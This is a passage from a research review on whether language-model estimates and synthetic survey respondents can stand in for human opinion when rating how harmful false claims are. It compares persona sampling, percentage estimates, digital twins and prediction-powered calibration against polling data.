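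Gong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's estimates were better than average on abortion, but they infer this from the wording of the questions. They turned each question into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that represents a text's meaning, and used those numbers to predict the error in GPT-4o-mini's estimates. Questions with a higher 87th number tended to have smaller errors, and were also more likely to be ones GPT-4.5 had labeled as about abortion (a correlation of 0.43).

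This is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.43 means that the abortion label accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in number 87, and the other 99 numbers also affect the prediction. Some of them predict larger errors on abortion questions. For example, higher values of number 35 also went with smaller errors, but abortion questions tended to have slightly lower values. With 100 numbers for only 84 questions, many different sets of coefficients would fit the errors almost equally well, so no single coefficient is strong evidence.

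The researchers had the human answers and the estimates for every abortion question, so they could have answered this directly by averaging the errors on those questions alone, but they do not report such an average. Their similar inference about questions on race and gender attitudes has the same weakness. None of the correlations they report for immigration is strong enough to support even a tentative conclusion.

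### What post-training does to group differences

*Emulate or Estimate?* found that group differences were too narrow in base models' answers and too wide in post-trained models' answers. It also tested whether the better method depends on how developers trained the model. Its questions about the economy came from a September 2019 Pew survey, and the groups were Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with upper incomes. When the models played respondents, they answered each question 100 times per group, in their own words and without seeing the options. Another model then matched each reply to an option.

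For each of the 15 possible pairs of groups, the researchers compared the distance between the two groups in the model's answers with the distance in people's answers. A ratio of 1 would mean that simulated groups differed as much as real ones:

| | Group differences relative to people's | Error as respondents | Error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.69 | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.24 | 0.458 | 0.213 |
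| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 2.01 | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 2.06 | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.142 |
| Uniform guess | | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The errors are total variation distances from people's answers. Base models more accurately ranked the pairs of groups by how much they differed, but their errors as respondents were close to those of a uniform guess. They did clearly better than the uniform guess on Wasserstein distance, which means they often missed the exact answer but landed near it.

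The base models' ratios of about 0.7 may be slightly too high, because chance adds to the apparent differences between groups. Two batches of 100 answers from the same evenly divided group would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone. Some of the contrast between base and post-trained models could also come from the prompts. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models followed an instruction to answer as a person with a given attribute.

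A model can double the difference between groups just by varying its answers too little within each group. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 84 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, a gap of 48 points. A model that gave each party's majority answer every time would show 100 percent and 0 percent, a gap of 100 points. In the same survey, 64 percent of women and 55 percent of men wanted abortion legal. The majority answer is the same for both, so the same model would show no gap between them.

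Giving a single answer for each group could therefore exaggerate the gap between parties and also shrink the gap between women and men, as newer models did in their harm ratings. *Emulate or Estimate?* did not include gender or abortion, so its results suggest this hypothesis but do not test it. The hypothesis doesn't require a model to choose each group's true majority answer, because the gap depends on whether the model gives both groups the same answer.

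It is unclear why post-training reduces variety. The paper attributes this to the model playing a single character, a helpful assistant, which then imitates a Democrat or a Protestant. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all answers more predictable, whatever the character. Even with the temperature raised to 1.5, the post-trained models' replies had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as the base models' replies.

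Post-training generally improved the estimates when the researchers asked for percentages, but not for the 7B pair. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an error of 0.142. This means that about 14 percent of people would have to change their answers to match its estimate, compared with 27 percent for a uniform guess. Like GPT-4o-mini, Claude was less accurate for conservatives. Its error was 0.119 for very liberal people and 0.174 for very conservative people, even though a uniform guess is much closer to very conservative people's answers (0.235, against 0.343). Claude's error was therefore 65 percent lower than the uniform guess's for very liberal people and 26 percent lower for very conservative people.

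### Whether the estimates get the gender gap right

GPT-4o-mini could be equally accurate for women and men, as Gong and colleagues found, and still misestimate the gap between them. In the Pew figures, 64 percent of women and 55 percent of men, the gap is 9 points. Estimates of 68 and 51 percent would each be 4 points off and imply a gap of 17 points, while estimates of 60 and 59 percent would also each be 4 points off but imply a gap of 1 point.

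A test by Bang and colleagues is more discouraging. They asked models to estimate how 20 groups had answered 246 questions from a weekly American poll in October and November 2026. For broad groups such as men and women, the best model's estimates were about as accurate as surveying 34 members of the group. Assuming that every group matched the poll's overall result was more accurate, equivalent to surveying 179 members. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, the typical error would be about 8 percentage points for the model and 4 for the overall result.

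This comparison favors the overall result because it comes from the same poll, while the models were given no real answers. It also measures the level of each group's answers rather than the gaps between groups. A model that overstates support for legal abortion by 8 points among both women and men would still get the gap between them right. Bang and colleagues found that a model's errors for a group and for the whole population were strongly correlated, so much of the error should cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another.

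The direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published answers from population groups in about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys similar to those in its training data, the model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84 percent of the time, matching Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. A statistical model based on demographics was right 77 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Mistakes are most likely when groups hardly differ, as is often the case for women and men.

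### High scores for nearly flat distributions

A model can also score well without knowing much about a group. Liu and colleagues asked three models for percentages on World Values Survey questions without naming any country, then scored the replies against the answers of 66 countries and regions. Their alignment score is 1 minus the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to its maximum, so a perfect match scores 1. For one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, Mongolia ranked second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

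Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages that models tend to state. Comparing the scores with those of a uniform guess shows how little the high score means:

| | OLMo 3.1 32B | Uniform guess | Share of the guess's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

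The model's scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost identical, but it improved on a uniform guess far more for the United States. On the ANES abortion question, a uniform guess would have an alignment score of about 0.81, so a score of 0.85 would look high but be only slightly better than guessing. *Emulate or Estimate?* reports the uniform guess next to its results. Gong and colleagues do not, so their study shows that estimates beat persona sampling but not how much they beat a uniform guess.

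When Liu and colleagues did name the country, the percentages that models stated had average alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probabilities they gave to each option when answering in character. The advantage was almost entirely in the shape of the distribution, since the two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all answers are equally common), people's answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were somewhat too evenly spread, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

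As the ANES section mentioned, a model's answer in character differed from the one it listed as most common on 37 percent of questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good score for stated percentages doesn't show how the model will behave. They propose blending the percentages with the answer probabilities. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised agreement with the model's top answer from 72 to 96 percent. It also made the results less like people's answers, increasing the total variation distance from 0.288 to 0.338.

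The blend makes sense for predicting what a simulated respondent will do. But a fact-checking organization that wants to know what women think has no reason to prefer it, because matching the model's own habits doesn't help if the answer moves further from women's opinions.

### Whether the models remembered the polls

Good estimates could also come from memorized survey results. The 2022 Cooperative Election Study came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October of that year. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included results for their 20 groups, but they cannot rule it out. The Pew survey in *Emulate or Estimate?* dates from 2019, years before any model in that study was trained. Memorization could even explain why estimates beat persona sampling, because a model asked for percentages can copy them from a memorized table, while a model playing a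 respondent has to turn them into a single choice.

The best check is a poll that took place after training. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls in nine countries that began on or after October 1, 2026. Their 16 models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and their ranking barely changed. Memory of the exact results can't explain that. But most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better anyway, so the fairest comparison is between American questions:

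| Worth in respondents | General Social Survey | Older Pew questions | New American polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 30 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 345 on the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited American study, looks suspicious, and Bang and colleagues suggest memorization. However, that score is based on only 21 questions. Fable 5.2 scored about a third lower on the new polls than on the older Pew questions, while the two GPT models scored higher on the new polls. Memorization probably inflates some results for some models, but most of their ability doesn't depend on it.

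Doudkin asked models to recall the published results of a named survey. Three models declined all 180 requests when they were allowed to answer "unknown". When the prompt required a best recollection, two of them had somewhat lower average errors than with a neutral prompt (7.1 points instead of 7.7, and 7.3 instead of 8.8). That improvement is too small to suggest exact recall of the published figures, but it would fit a vague memory of them.

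Doudkin also calculated previously unpublished results for three narrow groups, such as Southern men under 30 with no education beyond high school. The questions, about events in people's lives, came from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. Two small models' estimates of the percentages were off by 7.5 points on average, while simulated respondents who ticked answers were off by about 13. Asking for percentages was therefore more accurate even for groups with no published table. But using the national result for all three groups was slightly more accurate still, off by 7.0 points, even though Doudkin had chosen groups that differed strongly from the nation.

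Abortion questions are especially prone to this problem because pollsters have asked them for decades and newspapers report the results by gender and party. A model could do well on them by recalling an old poll and adjusting it slightly. Nobody publishes national polls of how harmful people find individual false claims, so success on abortion policy questions may not carry over to claim harm ratings.

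### A distribution estimate for harm ratings

A distribution estimate for a harm rating would give the model the claim, the harm question and the scale, and ask what percentage of American women would choose each number from 1 to 6. A second request would ask the same about men. For the false claim that abortion always causes infertility, the replies might look like these invented figures:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
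|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 4.70 |
| Men | 15% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 3.65 |

This gives a gender gap of 1.05 points, with 65 percent of women but only 35 percent of men rating the claim 5 or 6. If women are half the population, the overall mean is 4.18. An organization could check that mean against a separate estimate for all adults, as it could with single ratings.

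The two estimates would also show whether models such as GPT-5-mini predict a gender gap that is missing from their answers as personas. If the estimates showed no gap either, asking for percentages would not fix the problem.

No published study seems to have tried asking for percentages with claim harm. Neumann and colleagues asked only for single ratings. They argue that researchers need to validate simulated opinions anew for each use, so the results on policy questions don't show whether the method works for claim harm.

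Researchers could not run that test on individual claims with the existing human ratings. About three women rated each claim in the TopicMisinfo dataset, too few to show how women's answers are distributed across six possible ratings. If women's true answers were spread evenly, even a perfect estimate would have an average total variation distance of about 0.6 from the ratings of three women. With 100 women per claim, the distance would fall to about 0.09. Researchers could pool the 61 ratings that women gave to abortion claims, but the pooled figures would not show which claims the model got wrong.

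The most similar studies are about offensive language. Amin and colleagues came closest to this method by having models estimate the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also has models predict the share of raters who would apply a label, and it shows why predicting the amount of disagreement is not enough. If 20 percent of raters find a comment offensive and the model predicts 80 percent, it gets the amount of disagreement right but the majority opinion wrong.

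Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, studied ratings on a scale, which are more like harm ratings. They used each text to predict how much people's ratings of offensive, hateful or toxic language would vary, and their predictions correlated moderately with the actual variation. The hardest texts to predict were those on which raters took opposite positions, and the predictions often understated that opposition. An abortion claim that some people rate 1 and others rate 6 would be a similar case.

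## Synthetic respondents against national polls

Some researchers and companies give a model the profile of a real survey respondent, rather than just a gender, and have it fill in the questionnaire as that person. They repeat this for a thousand or more profiles and tabulate the answers like a poll. The result is called a silicon sample, and a synthetic respondent meant to match one particular person is called a digital twin. A fact-checking organization could use a silicon sample to rate claims.

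No one has published a test of whether language model ratings of claim harm match public opinion, but several research teams have compared panels of synthetic respondents with national polls. The panels match the polls best on familiar questions that divide the parties. They match less well on other subjects, including immigration, and often even less well when the results are broken down by group.

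### Pew's test of digital twins

*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), published by Pew Research Center on September 30, 2026, examines whether digital twins can duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. It concludes that panels of digital twins are a poor guide to what the public thinks, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. It also covers topical questions, how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge, and how results vary between AI models.

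A chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, describes two typical errors. Synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they portray some answers as nearly universal.

Both errors can arise when synthetic respondents always give their group's majority answer. This could widen the gap between parties and hide the gap between women and men. Pew's finding is therefore compatible with the missing gender gaps in newer models' harm ratings.

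Black adults are one of the groups the synthetic panel represents worst. This matters for claim prioritization because the TopicMisinfo dataset has so few ratings from Black workers that an organization might want to add synthetic Black respondents.

Pew has some reason to welcome a negative result because of its own policy. Two days before the report came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. However, academic researchers with no polls of their own to defend have found similar problems.

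In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) liked Pew's study but asks which sample is right when the synthetic and human ones differ, and whether we should trust an online survey panel. Most people don't respond to polls, so pollsters can't draw truly random samples and rely on statistical models to correct for this. A skewed panel could make a view look more or less common than it is, but this is a less convincing explanation for the difference when the synthetic answers are nearly unanimous. Some of the dissenting answers in a human panel come from careless clicking, but the rest come from real people whose views the synthetic panel leaves out.

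### Relying on party

In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin looked more closely at how models arrive at their answers. They had 18 models, ranging from small ones that run on a local computer to large commercial ones, predict how respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study had answered 30 policy questions. The survey had more than 17,000 respondents. They chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data reached that far, so the models could benefit from any memory of that year's polls.

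A model can score well on accuracy just by giving everyone the most common answer. Shor and colleagues therefore also calculate the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of errors from always predicting the majority answer, and E₂ is the number the model makes. A model with no errors scores 1, a model that makes as many errors as always predicting the majority answer scores 0, and a model that makes more scores below 0.

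In the abortion results from Qi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was right for 53 percent of people, while predicting the most common answer for everyone would probably have been right for about 50 percent. Its proportional reduction in error (PRE) would then be (50 − 47) / 50, or 0.06. The other three models would have a PRE of −0.08 or lower.

Across the 30 policy questions, the 18 models did better than random guessing, but Shor and colleagues judge them too inaccurate for practical use by marketers or public officials. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to predict how well future models will do. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

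A rule based only on party can score fairly well. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 84 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases. In a sample with equal numbers of each, predicting "legal" for everyone is wrong 40 percent of the time. Predicting "legal" for every Democrat and "illegal" for every Republican is wrong 26 percent of the time, a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 0.35. But a panel that followed this rule would contain no Republicans who support legal abortion and no Democrats who oppose it.

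The next table applies the same kind of rule to abortion and to the question of transgender athletes playing on teams that don't match their birth sex:

| | People | Party rule | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: abortion legal in all or most cases | 84% | 100% | 16 |
| Republicans: abortion legal in all or most cases | 36% | 0% | 36 |
| Democrats: uncomfortable with transgender athletes on such teams | 55% | 0% | 55 |
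| Republicans: uncomfortable with transgender athletes on such teams | 91% | 100% | 9 |

Stereotyping is less accurate for whichever party is more divided. Republicans are more divided on abortion, so stereotyping could contribute to the kind of error that Pew found for them. It can't be the whole explanation, because stereotyping would misrepresent Democrats far more on transgender athletes.

Stereotyping also helps explain why the models did much worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Even if a model can predict the typical views of Republicans and of Black Americans, it still has to infer the views of Black Republicans, and its training data contains fewer examples of them. Some researchers and journalists had hoped that synthetic respondents would be most useful for these less common groups, because pollsters struggle to reach enough of their members.

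Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed a respondent's characteristics, but not the information or wording. This alone could move the estimate for the whole public by 10 points or more, while the real gap between women and men in Pew's abortion survey was 9 points. The gap between simulated women and men wouldn't change if a new order moved both groups' answers equally, but an organization can't assume that it does. The organization could shuffle the order for each respondent and average the results. That would make the estimate steadier but no more accurate.

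### Right averages, wrong spread and wrong connections

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and asked it to score how warmly each person felt toward 11 social and political groups, a measure called a feeling thermometer. The average scores were close to the survey's, but the synthetic scores varied less than people's, and they concluded that the method is not reliable for statistical inference.

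Too little variation among synthetic responses makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for people's scores and 10 for synthetic scores. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the mean is 25 / √1000, or 0.79 points, for people and 0.32 for the synthetic sample. A researcher who relied on the second figure would think the synthetic sample was as informative as a sample of 6,250 people. Generating more synthetic respondents would shrink the standard error further but would not correct the model's mistakes.

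Shor and colleagues, summarizing the study, write that the correct averages also hid wrong connections between people's characteristics and their opinions. They add that the synthetic answers changed substantially as the model was updated and were worse when the profiles left out party and ideology. They think later researchers have too often cited the study as a success because the averages matched.

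Opinions also relate to one another differently in models than in people. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. It measured constraint, which is how well a person's opinion on one question predicts their opinions on others. Constraint is high if, for example, everyone who supports legal abortion also supports transgender rights and citizenship for unauthorized immigrants.

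Barrie and Cerina estimated the correlation between each pair of questions, treating the answers as rough measures of an underlying attitude. They then summarized these correlations in two ways. The first is the share of the variation in answers that lies along a single line, called the first principal component. In opinion surveys, this line often runs roughly from the political left to the right. The second uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 if the answers are unrelated and 0 if any of them follows exactly from the others.

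Three questions are enough to show how the measures work. If every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + 2r) / 3 and the determinant is (1 − r)² × (1 + 2r):

| Correlation between each pair of questions | Share of the first component | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 53% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 0.10 |

The synthetic respondents had substantially higher constraint than people. Much of it came from their demographic profiles, since constraint fell far more for the models than for people when Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits. A synthetic respondent's opinions tend to be related because the model derived them from the same profile, while a real person's opinions may be related for reasons that have little to do with demographics.

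The models also put too much weight on the main dimension of disagreement and missed weaker ones. Many people don't fit neatly on the main dimension, such as the adults who told Pew they favored both restricting transgender athletes and protecting transgender people from discrimination. A panel whose opinions all follow one left-to-right line would tend to include too few such people, so an organization using it could misjudge who is concerned about false claims about transgender people.

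A synthetic panel could match the poll averages on abortion, immigration and transgender rights separately and still be wrong about how often people hold particular combinations of views on those issues.

### Error by subject and by group

The American polling company Verasight has published a series of reports since 2025 comparing synthetic respondents with real ones. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic surveys fall short. Its reports are still useful because they cover many subjects, and because the company later tried to make the synthetic method work as well as possible.

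The first comparison used a survey of 1,500 American adults. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* reports an average error of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, and about 8 points for demographic groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes further results showing that even the best model overstated disapproval of President Trump, and that its estimate for Black respondents was off by as much as 15 points. About 3 percent of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did.

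Errors were larger on questions that went beyond the models' training data. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found an error of 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration. Neither using GPT-5 nor giving the model more data reliably reduced the error. Immigration is a prominent partisan issue, so prominence alone doesn't make the models accurate. Pollsters have asked whether people approve of the president in nearly the same words for decades, while questions about immigration policy vary a lot in wording and answer options.

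The company's June 2026 report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describes the strongest synthetic polling system its researchers could build. The system's average error was 6.6 points overall but 10 to 14 points for party groups, and it was again weak on immigration. The report concludes that synthetic samples can reproduce the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else.

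These errors are easier to judge as sample sizes. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a random sample of n people has an average error of about 0.8 × √(0.25 / n). Solving for n gives the number of people whose answers would be about as accurate:

| Verasight's comparison | Average error in points | Random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| First report, best model | 4 | 100 people |
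| Strongest system, all adults | 6.6 | 37 people |
| First report, demographic groups | 8 | 25 people |
| Strongest system, party groups | 10–14 | 8–16 people |
| Immigration attitudes | 11.3 | 12 people |
| Market research | 19.8 | 4 people |

The last row comes from *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, in which Morris and Leff found that a model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee. The table's numbers would be somewhat lower for questions that divide people unevenly, since a small sample is more accurate on those. The numbers fit fairly well with Bang and colleagues' finding that leading models were worth 36 to 54 respondents on new American polls.

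In one respect, the comparison makes the models look better than they are. A random sample's error is equally likely to be in either direction, and it shrinks as more people answer. A model's error on immigration may be in the same direction on every question, and a larger synthetic sample doesn't reduce it.

The type of question matters too. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 adults, and had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the model failed on both political and other questions. Where people could choose several answers, the model left out some of the options they chose. The follow-up question in the harm experiments, which asked raters to name the groups a claim could harm, also allowed several answers.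 A synthetic panel might name women for every abortion claim and never name a religious minority that some real raters named.

### The evidence for synthetic samples

The best-known result in favor of synthetic samples is about voting. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short descriptions of thousands of ANES respondents and had it predict how each person voted for president. The predictions matched their actual choices about 90 percent of the time. *AI-generated survey data*, a research summary still in progress, gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between predicted and actual votes in three election years. It also compares how strongly people's characteristics and answers were linked in the synthetic and human data, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The two sets of values differed by 0.026 on average.

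That last figure is hard to reconcile with the distorted connections that Bisbee and colleagues and Barrie and Cerina found. One possible reason is that the original GPT-3 was a base model, while Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT's model, which had further training as an assistant. Such training seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers and widen the differences between groups.

Voting is also unusually easy to predict. In recent presidential elections, around nine in ten Democrats and Republicans who voted chose their own party's candidate. When a profile includes the person's party, predicting the vote from party alone would be right about as often as GPT-3 was. GPT-3's 90 percent accuracy on votes is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would predict opinions on abortion, where more than a third of Republicans disagree with most of their party.

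A second line of evidence comes from simulating specific people. Shor and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2024), who built AI agents to simulate real individuals and found that they reproduced those people's General Social Survey answers with high accuracy. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers measured the agents against the participants' own consistency over two weeks. If a woman repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks and her agent matches 64 percent of her answers, the agent's normalized accuracy is 64 / 80, or 0.8. This is fairer than expecting the agent to predict her answers better than she can, but it can still give the agent a lot of credit for answers that nearly everyone shares.

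Toubia (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion about digital twins. The twins captured some of the relative differences among people, such as which of two people is more favorable to something, but not yet the unique judgments of individuals.

The strongest recent evidence is about predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages, the questions and descriptions of hypothetical participants, and had it estimate the answers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, according to a summary by QUT, an Australian university. Recht also describes new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of economics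 trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

Predicting an experiment is easier in one way than predicting a poll, because errors in the level of support can mostly cancel out when the model predicts a change. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50 to 56 percent, and a model predicts a rise from 62 to 69 percent. The model is at least 12 points off on the level of support but only 1 point off on the effect of the message. Its predicted effects can also correlate strongly with the actual effects even if every prediction is twice the actual size, as long as it ranks the effects correctly.

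A model's success at predicting experimental results is weak evidence that it can predict gender gaps in harm ratings. In an experiment, the model simulates the same people in both conditions and only the message changes, so its mistakes about those people can cancel out when the conditions are compared. When women are compared with men, the personas change, and any mistake about what women or men are like becomes part of the predicted gap.

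Whether models can predict the results of experiments may be more relevant to the harm a claim causes than to the harm people perceive. For example, researchers could show a false claim about immigrants to a random half of a sample and then measure everyone's attitudes to immigrants. If models can predict such results, they could help forecast which claims would make people more hostile. The experiment would measure only short-term changes in attitudes, not whether anyone acted on them.

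Recht makes a similar distinction. He thinks language models are excellent for prediction, and that the real disagreement is about whether their output can count as a measurement of public opinion. Accuracy is enough for a forecast but not for a measurement, which has to come from something that exists. Even an accurate forecast would only tell an organization what women are likely to say about a claim, not what they have said.

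### A test on elections that had not happened yet

Polls and synthetic samples can both be checked against election results, which helps show which to trust. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared them on 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed model of its population, which they had adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so GPT-6 Sol could not have seen the results.

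| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better than the synthetic forecasts. Part of each error is a general lean toward Republicans, and the rest is variation between states. Subtracting the square of the lean from the square of the total error, then taking the square root, leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference that small could be due to chance.

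The result is impressive for a method that interviews no one in the state, but some of the accuracy must come from the 2024 votes and Pew surveys used in the population model. No earlier election or national survey records how harmful women and men in each state find a given claim, so an organization could not adjust a synthetic panel's harm ratings in the same way.

The researchers also compared the synthetic answers with estimates for demographic groups from the CNN Voter Poll. GPT-6 Sol usually got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents, and people who had not voted in 2024, who have no firm party loyalty for a model to rely on. In the June 2026 report, group estimates were also too close to an even split.

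Pew found the opposite error, with group differences that were too large. The answer format may explain this. Asking for probabilities tends to spread answers across the options, while asking a synthetic respondent to pick one option tends to concentrate them. If a model gives Democrats a 70 percent chance and Republicans a 45 percent chance of favoring legal abortion, averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 25 points, about half the 48 points in Pew's survey. If each synthetic respondent instead picks the more likely answer, the gap is 100 points.

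An organization therefore can't correct a synthetic panel by always shrinking the differences between groups or always enlarging them. If its panel shows women rating an abortion claim one point higher than men, the real gap could be half a point or two points, and the organization can't tell which from the panel's answers.

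## Combining model ratings with a small human sample

An organization that can't tell whether its model exaggerates or understates the gender gap can have people rate some of the same claims and use their ratings to correct the model's. With a suitable human sample, this gives an unbiased average for women or men even if the model is biased. The reduction in human ratings needed depends on how closely the model's ratings track people's, and so far it has been modest. The method also corrects only averages, whereas prioritizing claims requires a rating for each one.

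### Resembling people is not enough

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then rely on the model alone in a related setting. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers for part of the new data, measure the model's errors there, and adjust the final estimate.

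Model results can be misleading even when they resemble human results. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues, who had models repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent.

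Even small errors in model ratings can distort a comparison between women and men if the errors differ by gender. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

Researchers can use a model's ratings without correction only if two conditions hold, which Hullman and colleagues take from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The model's training data must not include the kind of material researchers test it on, and its errors must not change the quantity they want to estimate. The first condition is doubtful for the TopicMisinfo claims, because most of them come from published fact-checks. The second is hard to establish without the human answers, which would make the model unnecessary.

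### How prediction-powered inference works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a calibration method that works with any model. It needs a large set of claims that only the model has rated, and a small set that both the model and people have rated. For a mean, it has three steps:

1. Average the model's ratings over the large set.
2. For each claim in the small set, subtract the model's rating from the human rating, and average the differences.
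3. Add the two results.

The second step estimates the model's average error, which the paper calls the rectifier. The uncertainty comes from both sets:

standard error = √(variance of model ratings / N + variance of differences / n)

Here N is the number of claims in the large set and n the number in the small one.

In an invented example, a model asked to answer as a woman gives 1,000 claims a mean harm rating of 4.2. On 100 further claims, women's mean ratings average 0.6 points below the model's, so the corrected mean is 4.2 − 0.6, or 3.6. The standard deviations are 1.2 for the model's ratings, 1.0 for the differences between the model's ratings and women's mean ratings, and 1.5 for women's mean ratings. The standard error of the corrected mean is √(1.2² / 1,000 + 1.0² / 100), or 0.107, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.4 to 3.8.

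With only the 100 human-rated claims, the standard error would be 1.5 / √100, or 0.150. Reaching 0.107 with human ratings alone would take about 197 claims, so adding the model's ratings improves precision as much as having people rate about 97 more claims. Even a million model ratings would lower the standard error only to 0.100, because the average difference between human and model ratings would still be estimated from just 100 claims.

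A biased model can improve an unbiased estimate. Suppose the model's mean rating was 4.3 on the 100 claims and 4.2 on the 1,000, while women's mean on the 100 was 3.7. The model's means suggest that the 100 claims were slightly more harmful than average, so the method lowers women's mean by the same 0.1 points, to 3.6. The model's tendency to rate everything too high affects both of its means, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call a difference estimator.

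The method also works for shares of claims. Suppose the model rates 40 percent of the claims in the large set 5 or 6. In the small set, it gives those ratings to 45 percent of claims, while women's mean rating is at least 5 for 30 percent. The difference is 15 percentage points, so the corrected share for the large set is 40 − 15, or 25 percent.

### How much weight to give the model

The original method can make an estimate worse. If the differences in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, as large as that of women's ratings, the corrected mean would be only as precise as a mean from 94 human-rated claims, fewer than the organization already had.

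Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this by adding a weight, λ, that adjusts how much the model contributes:

corrected mean = human mean on small set + λ × (model's mean on large set − model's mean on small set)

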